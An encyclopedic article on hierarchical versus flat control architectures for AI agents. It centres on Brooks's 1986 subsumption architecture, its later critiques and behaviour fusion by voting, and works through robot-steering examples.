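# Top-down hierarchical and bottom-up modular architectures for controlling AI agents

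## Ways one part of an agent can control another

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. It may be a wheeled robot or a program that runs on a language model. Most useful agents can do several things, which sometimes conflict. For example, when a delivery robot heading for an office bumps into a chair, it may need to turn one way to reach the office and another to avoid the chair. Its next action depends on its architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of its parts and of the ways they can affect one another.

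Engineers have built that arrangement in two broad ways. In a hierarchical architecture, higher parts control lower ones by setting their goals, choosing among them or overruling them. In a flat architecture, the parts are independent skills with no standing authority over one another, and behaviour comes from whichever skill is active. The choice between the two goes back to the robots of the 1980s, especially Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986. Builders of language-model agents now face the same choice, because they can put one agent in charge of others or give a single agent a library of skills.

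### Controllers and the sense-plan-act robot

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter on feedback, treats a loop of sensing, computation and actuation as central to the subject, with thermostats and cruise control as everyday examples. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature (the set point) and switches the heating on or off. As the room warms, the measurement changes and the loop repeats. The thermostat still works if somebody opens a window, because it responds to the difference between the two temperatures (the error), whatever its cause.

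*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes sense-plan-act, the design that dominated robot control until the mid-1980s. A sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world, a planner used the model to plan how to reach a goal, and an execution system carried out the plan. Information flowed one way, from sensors to motors, and researchers put nearly all their effort into modelling and planning because they regarded execution as the easy part.

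The best-known example is Shakey, which SRI International developed between 1966 and 1972 (Robohub, *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award*, 2017). It perceived its world, planned how to reach a goal and then acted on the plan, as Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey*. While Shakey acted, its execution program kept checking which part of the plan still fitted the state of the world, and called the planner again when none did, according to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*.

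Such checks reduce the design's main weakness but don't remove it. Planning takes time, and the world may change before the plan is ready. A step may also turn out differently from what the planner assumed, so that later steps run in the wrong situation. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the person who chases the robot to press its stop button. Brooks (1986) also complained, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, that engineers had to build every link of the chain before the robot could run at all, and that any later change to a link either had to preserve its interfaces or forced changes in the neighbouring links.

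### Four relations, shown on one robot

*Hierarchical Control*, a section of an online AI textbook, uses a simple delivery robot to show what it can mean for one part of an agent to govern another. The robot moves at constant speed, cannot stop, and can steer left, steer right or go straight. It has no map, only a position sensor and a single whisker that detects contact with an obstacle. In its three-layer controller, the top layer holds a list of places to visit, the middle layer steers towards a target and around obstacles, and the bottom layer controls the wheels and reports the sensor readings.

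The top layer sets the middle layer's goal but does not deal with obstacles. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer then controls every turn, steering left if the whisker touches something and towards the target otherwise.

A robot with several behaviours, such as following a wall and passing through a doorway, needs some part to select which one runs. Gat lists both as classic primitive behaviours. In the robots Gat describes, a component called the sequencer selects the behaviour and supplies its parameters, so selection and goal-setting often happen together.

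A higher part can also replace a lower part's output. Suppose a camera module detects a person ahead and sends "right" to the wheels just as the middle layer sends "left". If the wiring gives the camera module priority, the wheels receive only "right". Brooks called this suppression, one of the two override mechanisms in his architecture.

His other mechanism, inhibition, blocks a message without replacing it. Ramadge and Wonham developed a formal theory of blocking in control engineering. In their scheme, as IEEE's *Hierarchical Systems* summarises it, a supervisor monitors lower-level machines and enables or disables their transitions from one state to another. A supervisor on the delivery robot might disable left turns wherever a stairwell lies to the left, and the middle layer would still choose between right and straight ahead. However, the safety of blocking depends on what the machine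 does when it receives no command. The delivery robot cannot stop, so it would keep rolling if a supervisor blocked every steering message.

In all four relations the lower part cannot refuse, which separates governing from influence. The contract net, an older scheme for sharing work among agents, is a borderline case. As *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) explains, a manager announces a task, collects bids and assigns the task to the best bidder. The manager chooses who does the task, but only from the agents that chose to bid.

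### Acting through the lower part or in its place

A higher part of an agent can set a goal for a lower part to carry out, or it can replace the lower part's output with its own. Industrial engineers call the goal-setting version cascade control. GlobalSpec's *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* defines it as one feedback controller adjusting the set point of another. Its example is a heat exchanger, in which steam warms a liquid. The temperature controller sets the target steam flow for a second controller, which moves the steam valve. If the steam supply falters, the flow controller can correct the flow before the liquid has cooled much. For this to work, the inner loop, which controls flow, should be considerably faster than the outer loop, which controls temperature, as Schmidt notes in *Cascade Control*.

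A worked example in lecture slides from Lund University, Bernhardsson and Åström's *Bottom-Up Architectures*, shows how much the inner loop contributes. The first stage of their process has the transfer function $1/(s+1)$, a formula that relates the stage's output to its input; setting $s=0$ gives the long-run effect of a constant input. Without an inner loop, a constant disturbance of size 1 at the stage's input eventually shifts its output by 1. An inner controller with a gain of 5 changes the response to

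$$\frac{1}{s+1+5}=\frac{1}{s+6},$$

so the same disturbance shifts the output by only one sixth, and the stage settles six times as fast. All this happens before the outer controller has done anything. In the example the outer controller's gain also rises, from 0.37 to 0.55.

In subsumption, by contrast, higher layers suppress the results of lower ones and supersede them, in Gat's description. While the delivery robot's camera module controls the steering, the whisker's "turn left" no longer reaches the wheels, so the camera module must avoid chairs itself or the robot will hit them. If the higher layer only set goals for the lower one, the whisker reflex would keep working. An advantage of subsumption, which Brooks stressed, is that the lower layers still do something sensible if a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time. An inner loop in a cascade also keeps running, but towards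 the last set point it received, which may be out of date.

### Flat and hierarchical designs in notation

Let $x$ stand for the current situation, as the sensors report it, and let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ be skills, each of which maps a situation to an action. A flat design adds a selector $\sigma$ that maps the situation to the number of one skill. The agent's action is then

$$a=\pi_{\sigma(x)}(x).$$

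In the strictest version, the selector reads only the current input. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, call such designs reactive. A designer could even write the selector as a table that lists the right skill for every possible state. Gat objects to this approach, the "universal plan", because a robot often cannot determine which state it is in, and because the table ignores what the robot has just been doing, which is often informative.

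A hierarchical design stacks controllers that all run at the same time. Number the layers from the bottom. Layer $i$ has its own stored state $s_i$; it receives percepts $p_{i-1}$ from the layer below and commands $c_{i+1}$ from the layer above. *Hierarchical Control* gives each layer three functions, which in this numbering are

$$s_i' = \text{remember}_i(s_i,p_{i-1},c_{i+1})$$
$$c_i = \text{command}_i(s_i,p_{i-1},c_{i+1})$$
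$$p_i = \text{tell}_i(s_i,p_{i-1},c_{i+1})$$

The first updates the layer's state, the second sends a command down and the third sends a report up. Lower layers run faster.

The two designs are less distinct than the formulas make them look. A selector chooses which skill runs, and selection is one of the four ways one part can control another. The design counts as flat if the selector is a fixed rule with no goal, memory or clock of its own. If the selector has these, it is a controller ranked above the skills, which is one reason people dispute whether the designs differ in kind.

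Differences in speed have a rationale of their own. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, point to the Apollo spacecraft, where a slow guidance layer planned the trajectory and a fast control layer kept the craft on it. They also analyse a simplified model of a mountain biker, who has slow but accurate vision and fast but crude reflexes. In the simplest case, where an error neither grows nor fades by itself, the smallest worst-case error that the rider can guarantee comes to

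$$T_L+\frac{1}{2^{R_L}-1}+\frac{\delta}{2^{R_H}-1}.$$

Here $T_L$ is the delay of the reflexes in time steps, $R_L$ and $R_H$ are the bits per step that reflexes and vision can carry, and $\delta$ is the size of the bends in the trail relative to the bumps. The delay of vision does not appear because the rider sees the bends coming. Reflexes should therefore be quick even if they are coarse, and vision should be fine-grained even if it is slow. Human nerves fit this pattern. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, whereas the nerve for balance has about 20,000 much thicker and faster ones.

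In this model, the commands from the vision and reflex loops add up at the muscles. The loops run at different speeds, but neither can overrule the other.

### Top-down, bottom-up and modular

"Hierarchical" describes which parts of an agent can control which others, while "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe a direction, sometimes of information flow and sometimes of design work. Writers often cause confusion by using "hierarchical" as a synonym for "top-down" and "modular" as a synonym for "bottom-up". Moore treats control authority, information flow and time scale as separate axes, but grants that they are not wholly independent. The distinction between control and information flow matters even for the delivery robot, because commands flow down through its layers and reports of arrival flow up.

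Engineers can also build a hierarchy from the bottom. Bernhardsson and Åström's slides, whose theme is "Brick by brick", include a motor drive in which a position loop sets the goal of a velocity loop, which sets the goal of a current loop. This strict hierarchy is assembled from standard parts. Brooks likewise built and debugged his lowest layer before adding the next. Matni and colleagues instead start from one overall control problem and split it into decision-making, trajectory planning and feedback, which produces much the same kind of structure as the motor drive.

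Biggar and colleagues define a module as a group of elements that presents a fixed interface to everything outside it. Layers that interact only through defined commands and reports fit this definition well, and most hierarchies consist of such modules. Even sense-plan-act has three modules. It is therefore more useful to distinguish architectures by whether their modules are ranked than by whether they have modules.

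### Five measures of predictable control

Control is predictable when people can know its results beforehand. Engineers can check at least five aspects of this separately: how much the outcome varies from run to run, how far an error spreads, whether limits hold, how adding a part affects the rest of the agent, and what anyone can prove in advance.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' results vary between runs. They ran agents based on 15 language models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general research-assistant tasks and one of customer service. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores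 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order.

How errors spread depends on whether one part detects another's failure. Gat's rule was that a behaviour may fail but should always detect when it has, so that a higher part can recover. The delivery robot's middle layer reports whether the robot arrived, but the textbook's code for the top layer moves on to the next place either way, so a blocked corridor causes a missed delivery. For language-model agents, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 0.2 and compared success rates with and without these failures. Most models still performed well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

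Averages hide the rare events that show whether limits on an agent hold. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that commits a trivial violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that causes a disaster (severity 1) in 1% of them. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends measuring the agent's whole course of action, since an agent can take a forbidden step and still reach a correct final result.

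An engineer can measure the effect of adding a part by rerunning the old tests and counting what changed, but sometimes a theorem works better. Biggar and colleagues proved that, in the reactive designs they study, changing a whole module has no wider effects than changing a single action. If an addition stays inside one module, the engineer has to verify only that module again. The properties being verified describe order in time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the centre and, after that, the corner", and a proof of such a property is only as reliable as its model of what each action does.

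An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a robot that misses the same delivery every day is consistent but unsuccessful. A supervisor may provably keep a robot safe by keeping it off the stairs, even if the robot's route changes on every trip. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally safer, more robust and better at judging their own chances of success than small ones, but often less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

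Their experiment compares models but doesn't show which architecture works better, since they used a single arrangement of tools and prompts for each benchmark. A fair test of flat against hierarchical control would keep the model the same and vary the arrangement, using enough different tasks to rule out the possibility that one arrangement just happened to suit the tasks chosen. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge, so an agent may appear better only because it suits particular tasks.

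## 1986: Brooks's subsumption architecture

In 1984 Rodney Brooks was a new professor at MIT, trying to get mobile robots to work outside simulation. His programs estimated the error in their model of the world, and his planners had to allow for every possibility within that error. This took more and more mathematics, Brooks recalls in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018). That December he spent a month with his in-laws in Thailand, where he watched insects hunt, forage and dodge his hand. Some of them had perhaps 100,000 neurons, which he thought too few for the calculations his robots had to do, according to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019). He concluded that evolution had probably started with simple connections from perception to action, without any model of the world.

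Brooks developed this idea into the subsumption architecture, which he described in March 1986 in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. The journal's editor printed the paper against the advice of both reviewers. Other engineers later developed the approach into behaviour trees, which now control many video-game characters and robots.

### Dividing the controller by behaviour

Brooks divided a robot's controller by the robot's observable behaviour, rather than by internal function as in sense-plan-act. He called the parts task-achieving behaviours, and each one runs from sensors to motors. If an engineer removes exploration, Brooks's robot still wanders and avoids obstacles, whereas a sense-plan-act robot can't do anything without its planner.

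Brooks listed eight levels of competence as a guide:

| Level | What the robot can do | State of the work in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects, moving or still | Working |
| 1 | Wander without hitting things | Working |
| 2 | Explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable | Partly working |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes | Not built |
| 4 | Notice changes in the fixed surroundings | Not built |
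| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them | Not built |
| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world | Not built |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit | Not built |

A level is an informal description of what the robot should do in any environment it will meet, and a layer is the machinery that produces that behaviour. Each level includes the ones before it, so a robot that explores must also avoid contact, and each step up narrows the range of acceptable behaviour. Brooks included planning at levels 3, 6 and 7, on top of a robot that already worked without it.

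Dividing the controller into layers was meant to help with conflicting goals. Brooks's example is a robot that inspects railway track. When a train comes, getting off the track matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot must also keep its balance while it moves. In a layered controller, all the layers run at once, each serving its own goal, and the controller chooses between their commands only at the end. The designer therefore doesn't have to build a part that decides in advance which goal to pursue.

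Sensors that disagree also cause less trouble, because each layer can use whichever readings suit its task without first combining them all into one description. Brooks cites a finding that pigeons have more than four independent senses of direction and seem to rely on one at a time, depending on conditions.

### Modules, wires and time constants

Each layer is a network of small modules. A module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by rule. It also has a few variables for storing data. Brooks never needed more than sixteen states for a module. In each state, the module either sends a message, sets a variable, uses a test to choose between two next states, or waits until a message arrives or a time limit passes.

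For example, the Avoid module waits until it has received both a force, which represents nearby obstacles, and a heading, which represents where the robot should go. It combines the two into a direction of travel and tests whether the resulting movement is big enough to be worth making. If so, it sends a motor command. Either way, it then goes back to waiting.

Modules communicate only by sending messages along wires. They share no memory or clock, and a receiver never confirms that a message has arrived. Each input holds a single message, so a new one overwrites the last even if the module has not read it. Brooks says that messages get lost "quite often". *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reports that on his later robots, a module might send ten messages for every one that the receiver examined. Losing sensor readings does little harm because only the newest one matters, but losing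 a command is more serious. The module that turns the robot ignores new headings while the robot is moving, so a layer that needs the robot to reach a particular place has to check where it went.

Higher layers override lower ones through extra wires. Brooks gives this example in his specification language:

```
(defwire 1 (avoid command) ((suppress (turn command) 20.0)))
```

The wire belongs to level 1 and runs from Avoid's command output to the command input of Turn, a level 0 module. When Avoid sends a command, it replaces any input from Turn's usual source and blocks that source for the next 20 units of time. The units are evidently seconds, because the September 1985 memo version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes an inhibition of 2.0 as lasting two seconds. An inhibiting wire instead ends at a module's output and discards whatever the module sends during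 the set period.

The designer chooses these periods by hand. In the memo, suppression by Avoid lasts only 1.5 seconds. If the period is too short, commands from the lower layer get through between two commands from the higher one. If it is too long, the lower layer stays blocked after the higher one has finished.

### One encounter through three layers

Suppose the robot is standing in a laboratory with only level 0 running, and a person walks towards it. The Sonar module turns the latest range readings into a map of obstacles around the robot. Feelforce treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away and adds up the pushes. Once the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to Turn. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command to Forward, which drives it. Meanwhile, Collide checks the map and sends Forward a halt signal if anything is straight ahead. With these modules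 alone, the robot moves to an open space and stays there until something approaches.

Level 1 adds two modules. Wander produces a random heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid bends that heading away from obstacles and sends the result to Turn. If the person now steps into the robot's path, Runaway may send an escape command, but Avoid's command suppresses it. The robot still dodges the person because Avoid uses the force that Feelforce calculated.

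Like the delivery robot's camera module, Avoid therefore has to steer around obstacles itself, but it can take the measurements it needs from the layer below. Collide's halt signal still works because no level 1 wire interferes with it.

At level 2, Whenlook monitors whether the robot is busy. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook resets the modules that plan and track movement and inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays where it is while it looks around. A module called Look then starts a search for a corridor of free space and passes any good candidate to Pathplan as an angle and a distance. Pathplan sends a heading to the same input of Avoid that Wander normally uses, which suppresses Wander's random headings.

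If the person is in the way again, Avoid changes Pathplan's heading just as it changed Wander's, and the robot leaves its intended line. A module called Integrate adds up the movements measured by the wheel sensors. Pathplan keeps comparing the total with the goal and sending new headings until the robot is close enough. Pathplan then stops, and the robot goes back to wandering.

The effect of a suppressing wire therefore depends on where it ends. The wire from Avoid to Turn replaces one motor command with another, while the wire from Pathplan to Avoid replaces one goal with another. Avoid then determines how to pursue the new goal, much as the inner controller in a cascade pursues a target set by the outer one. Brooks used a single mechanism both to replace actions and to set goals.

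### Adding up the forces

In the 1986 design, the push from an obstacle falls with the square of its distance. Let $d_i$ be the distance to obstacle $i$, $\mathbf{u}_i$ an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it, and $\mathbf{g}$ the desired heading, treated as a pull. Avoid then works with

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathbf{g}-\sum_i\frac{k}{d_i^{2}}\,\mathbf{u}_i ,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the pushes. Brooks does not give values for $k$ or for the length of $\mathbf{g}$, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Take $k=1$, distances in metres, and a pull of 2 straight ahead. In the memo's code, the threshold is 1.0 for Avoid and 3.0 for Runaway. The example treats both as plain sizes of force, although Avoid's test really filtered out movements that would take less than a second.

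Write each force as a pair of numbers, forward first and then left. A chair stands 1 metre away, 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, and a cabinet stands 2 metres away directly to the right. The chair pushes with $(-0.87,-0.50)$ and the cabinet with $(0,0.25)$, which makes $(-0.87,-0.25)$ together. That force has a size of 0.90, too small for Runaway to act. Adding the pull gives

$$(2,0)+(-0.87,-0.25)=(1.13,-0.25),$$

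which has a size of 1.16 and points about 12 degrees to the right. Avoid sends that heading, and the robot passes the chair.

Suppose the chair is replaced by a person in the same direction but only half a metre away. Halving the distance makes the push four times as strong, and the combined push becomes $(-3.46,-1.75)$, with a size of 3.88. Runaway outputs a command to retreat at 153 degrees to the right of the original heading. Avoid adds the pull and gets $(-1.46,-1.75)$, or 130 degrees to the right. Turn receives only Avoid's command. Both commands would take the robot away from the person, but Avoid's stays closer to the original heading.

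The memo used the fifth power of distance instead of the square, so very close objects dominated and distant ones hardly counted. Under that rule, the person at half a metre would push with a force of 32 instead of 4. The choice seems not to have mattered much, since Brooks's 1986 paper reports that halting and running away together allowed the robot to operate with a wide range of force functions and very coarsely calibrated sonars.

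### What the robot did and where it got stuck

Brooks first tested the controller on a simulated robot. Each turn and forward movement had a random error of up to 5 per cent, and the simulated sonar beams were noisy and could bounce off several walls. With levels 0 and 1 running, the robot wandered without hitting anything. For the level 2 test, Brooks replaced the unfinished vision module with one that supplied exact descriptions of two corridors. The robot followed the corridors and steered around an obstacle on the way. It finished near its goals rather than exactly on them because the Pathplan module relied on the reported movements and could not detect the errors in them.

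Brooks named the physical robot Allen, after the AI researcher Allen Newell. It was about 17 inches wide and 30 inches high and carried a ring of twelve sonars. Most of the computing ran on a separate machine, linked to the robot by radio. Allen wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision, though Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". Two people could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives. With level 2 running, it headed for the most distant point its sonars could detect and reached it despite detours around people who walked in front of it.

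For comparison, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart took about 15 minutes to travel one metre in the 1970s. The Cart used cameras and older computers, however, so architecture explains only part of the difference in speed. Brooks did not run a sense-plan-act controller on Allen, and he does not report how many trials he ran. His results show that a controller with no central planner could keep a real robot moving safely among people, but not how reliable it was compared with the alternatives.

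Brooks reported that the robot sometimes got stuck. If the sonars were wrong and it chose a goal on the far side of a wall, it usually drove up to the wall and stopped. The illustrative numbers show why. If the wall is a single obstacle straight ahead at distance $d$, the total force on the robot is $2-1/d^2$, which falls below Avoid's threshold of 1 once the robot is within a metre of the wall. Runaway, with its threshold of 3, acts only within about 0.58 metres. Between those distances, neither module sends a command, so the robot stops.

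Whenlook breaks the deadlock by resetting Pathplan and starting a search for another corridor once it detects that the robot has been idle for a few seconds. Pathplan cannot break the deadlock itself because, in the memo's code, it waits for a report of movement before it sends another heading, and a stationary robot produces no such report.

The robot recovers by giving up its goal, without any module detecting that the goal was unreachable. Whenlook would respond the same way if the robot had arrived and was idle. This makes the recovery simple and general, but the robot learns nothing from the failure and could choose the same goal if the sonars made the same error again.

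### Ranked from above, built from below

Subsumption is hierarchical in the usual sense, because the wiring fixes which modules can override which. For example, it always lets Avoid replace Runaway's commands, but not the reverse. The network never changes while the robot runs, so the wiring diagram shows the ranking.

Brooks nevertheless wrote in 1991 that his robots had "no hierarchical arrangement". He meant that no process calls another as a subroutine, handing it a job and waiting for the answer. In that sense he was right. Avoid never requests a force from Feelforce; Feelforce sends one whenever it has a new map, whether or not another module uses it. The disagreement is therefore over the word "hierarchical", because higher layers in subsumption can override lower ones, but there is no chain of requests and replies.

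Brooks built the system from the bottom up and did not change level 0 once it worked. Level 1 reads data from level 0 and injects its own data into it, but level 0 contains no references to level 1 and works just as well without it. Control is also distributed within each layer, with no module in charge of the others.

Lower layers also influence higher ones. Brooks (1990) explains in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that in Allen, the top layer set a heading but the avoidance layer altered it, so the top layer had to track the robot's real movements and send corrections. The avoidance layer could not overrule the top layer, but it affected where the robot went at every step.

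### Robustness and incremental building

Brooks's argument for robustness depends on the time limits on suppression. A higher layer keeps control only as long as it keeps sending messages, so if it stalls, its suppression expires and commands from lower layers get through again.

In the memo's wiring, each heading from Pathplan blocks Wander's headings for 15 seconds, and Wander produces one about every 10 seconds. If Pathplan freezes, a random heading should therefore reach Avoid within about 25 seconds. The robot then wanders, still avoiding obstacles, even though no module has diagnosed a fault. In a sense-plan-act robot, by contrast, a frozen planner leaves the execution system with nothing new to carry out.

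The long time limits of 1986 were a weakness. If Avoid sent one command and then failed, Turn would ignore Runaway for up to 20 seconds, although Collide could still halt the robot. Brooks later required higher layers to send messages continuously to keep control. Each message suppressed the lower layer for only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots, so a failed layer lost control almost at once.

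The argument covers a higher layer that stops sending commands, but not one that keeps sending bad ones. As long as Pathplan kept sending wrong headings, it would stay in control, and the robot would depend on whichever reflexes the higher layers had not overridden. In the 1986 design, these include Avoid's adjustments to the heading and Collide's halt signal, which protect well against collisions but would not stop the robot from going to the wrong place.

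Even that protection depends on the designer's choices. In the memo, a level 2 module called Grabber blocked the lower layers to let the sensors settle before a new plan, and Brooks noted that for two seconds the robot could not avoid objects that approached it. Another module blocked Collide's halt signal for 2.5 seconds while the robot turned on the spot. The 1986 paper describes neither module, but the architecture would still allow both, since a new layer may attach an overriding wire to any module below it. An engineer who wants to be sure that a reflex always works has to check every wire that later layers add.

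Brooks argues that building in steps has practical advantages. The team has a working robot as soon as the first layer is finished, and if a problem appears after they add a new layer, the fault is most likely in that layer or its connections. The wires carry little data, so each layer can have its own processor, and new abilities need not slow down old ones. The processors can be very simple. Brooks reports that a three-layer controller for two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, fit on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

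Brooks's rule against changing finished layers also worked on later robots. Genghis, a six-legged walker, first learned to stand, then to walk without sensing, and then to cope with rough ground, and according to Brooks each ability only added to the existing network. The first robot fit the rule less well, because its level 0 included an output reporting whether the motors were busy, which only level 2 used. The memo lists this as a shortcoming. The designer of the bottom layer has to guess which outputs later layers will need, or else go back and change it.

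A new layer can suppress the old behaviour even if the old code is unchanged. Brooks acknowledged that useful overall behaviour comes from the interaction of the parts, and that designers rely on this "without hard proofs". He listed combining more than a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

### The world as its own model

After 1986, Brooks extended his argument from control to representation, the information that a robot stores about its surroundings. "The world is its own best model", he wrote in 1990, because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot therefore needs to sense the world appropriately and often, and has little use for a complete internal copy. His students took this idea furthest with Herbert, a robot that collected drink cans and whose behaviours did not send messages to one another.

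Brooks said that he allowed partial models of the world, as long as they were not central, symbolic descriptions for a reasoning program to manipulate. Some readers thought he rejected all representation, a criticism he called invalid. He did say that he rejected explicit representations of goals within the machine. This is hard to reconcile with his robot Allen, whose Pathplan module stored its goal as an angle and a distance, and whose Integrate module kept a running total of how far the robot had moved.

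Müller (2007) argues in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* that Brooks's robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and are distinctive in having no central control. The 1986 robot supports this reading. It had a map of obstacles, a stored goal and an estimate of its own position, but each belonged to a different module, and no module used all three to decide what the robot should do.

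## 1987–1998: The limits of subsumption and the three-layer robot

The robot Herbert was a demanding test of control without a centre. It had to find empty drink cans in an ordinary office with people walking about, pick them up and bring them home. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes more than 40 independent behaviours running on 24 loosely connected processors. Together, these behaviours enabled the robot to find cans with a laser rangefinder, collect them with an arm, and steer home using a compass and proximity sensors.

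In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks explains how these behaviours cooperated without exchanging messages. The behaviour that looked for cans drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to reach once the wheels stopped. Brooks saw this as an advantage because no behaviour relied on a predicted next step, so the robot could respond at once when circumstances changed.

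Gat considers Herbert's abilities impressive even by 1998 standards but reports that the robot was very unreliable. There is no record that it ever completed a whole can retrieval flawlessly, and no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Herbert fell well short of long-term autonomy, which was Brooks's explicit goal when he introduced the architecture.

A robot can fail at a long task whatever its architecture. If a retrieval takes six steps and each step independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the robot completes only $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent, of its retrievals. Gat nevertheless suspects that subsumption's design is at fault, because it has no mechanism for managing complexity as behaviours accumulate.

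### The objections of Hartley and Pipitone

For evidence, Gat quotes at length from *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), in which Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone describe what went wrong when they used Brooks's design. Their main complaint is that the design is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently, and the upper layers become increasingly complex.

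Brooks's first robot, Allen, shows what they meant. The wire from Avoid ends at the input of Turn, in the middle of level 0, so whoever designs Avoid has to know that Turn ignores new headings while the robot is moving. A later layer may attach a wire to any module below it, so a layer lacks the fixed interface that Biggar and colleagues require of a module.

Hartley and Pipitone also found that even small changes to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, forced them to redesign the whole controller. Brooks had made much the same complaint about sense-plan-act. His rule of leaving finished layers alone avoids the problem only while the vehicle stays the same. If an engineer gave Allen faster motors, for example, more of its movements would take less than a second. Avoid, which filters out movements that short, would then discard commands it used to send.

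Brooks proposed removing most of the direct connections and letting behaviours "communicate through the world", as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Herbert's wheels might stop because a can is within reach or because the robot is wedged against a desk. Reaching for a missing can may waste only a few seconds, but in other tasks a wrong guess has worse consequences. To tell the two situations apart, the robot needs either a message from the behaviour that stopped the wheels or some memory of what it was doing.

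They also objected that deciding that one behaviour is at a higher level than another is "sometimes completely artificial". A delivery robot, for example, should recharge when its battery is low and make deliveries when the battery is full, yet neither ability is more advanced than the other. A designer can get round this by ranking recharging above delivery and having it send commands only when the battery is low, but the rank then expresses urgency, whereas Brooks's levels were supposed to express competence.

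Finally, Hartley and Pipitone argued that low levels should sometimes override high ones. Allen's halt signal already did so in the 1986 design, but only because Brooks had not wired anything to override it. *Subsumption and fuzzy-logic, experiments in behavior-based control of mobile robots* describes a wheeled robot whose designers addressed the problem more thoroughly by reversing the order of priority between layers.

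Reversing the order so that avoiding contact always takes priority would prevent the robot from ever pushing a door open or docking with its charger. Any fixed order will be wrong for some task, so a robot with varied tasks needs a way to change the order as it works.

Gat observes that these engineering objections concern subsumption's only mechanism for combining behaviours. David Kirsh's critique, also from 1991, addressed Brooks's larger claim that most intelligent behaviour needs no concepts. Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts, but argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require them or become much simpler with them.

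### What an override throws away

Rosenblatt and Payton had found a different fault in 1989. A behaviour that sends a single command discards other useful information, such as which other commands would have been acceptable. If a higher layer then overrides the command, all of the lower layer's information is lost.

Kaminka's lecture slides, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, give a steering example. An obstacle stands to the robot's left and the goal lies straight ahead, at 0 degrees. The avoidance behaviour allows any heading from 20 to 160 degrees to the right and rates 90 highest. The goal-seeking behaviour allows any heading within 30 degrees of straight ahead and rates 0 highest. If avoidance has priority, the robot turns 90 degrees away from its goal. If goal-seeking has priority, the robot drives at the obstacle. Any heading between 20 and 30 degrees to the right would satisfy both behaviours,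 but neither order of priority produces one.

Averaging the two preferred headings does not help either, because the result, 45 degrees, is outside the range that goal-seeking allows. The arbiter needs each behaviour's rating of all the alternatives, not just the one it prefers. Rosenblatt and Payton therefore had every behaviour give a weight to every possible command, and the robot carried out the command with the highest total. They also let any behaviour read the weights inside another, so that a module that sets speed could use the same safety estimates as one that sets the turn.

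Kaminka works through a second example with four possible headings. The last two columns show the effect of a rule that doubles one behaviour's weights and halves the other's, depending on whether an obstacle is close.

| Heading | Avoid | Seek goal | Plain total | Obstacle close | No obstacle close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 | +40 |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 | +5 |
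| 30° | +30 | +10 | +40 | +65 | +35 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 | +105 | −30 |

Using plain totals, the robot compromises and steers at 30 degrees. It turns almost completely around when an obstacle is close and steers at −20 degrees when none is.

The rule exists because compromise is sometimes dangerous. In another of Kaminka's cases, a distant goal requires high speed while a nearby obstacle requires a stop, and the weighted compromise slows the robot too little. Positive weights can also outweigh a finite negative one. In the table, avoidance gives the −20 degree heading a weight of −20, yet the heading's plain total is positive. A limit that must always hold therefore needs a weight of minus infinity, which amounts to a veto.

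Voting can involve hierarchy, even though it seems the flattest way to combine behaviours because each one contributes and none overrides another. A rule that adjusts the weights to suit the situation controls how much each behaviour counts. Kaminka calls such a rule a "meta-behavior".

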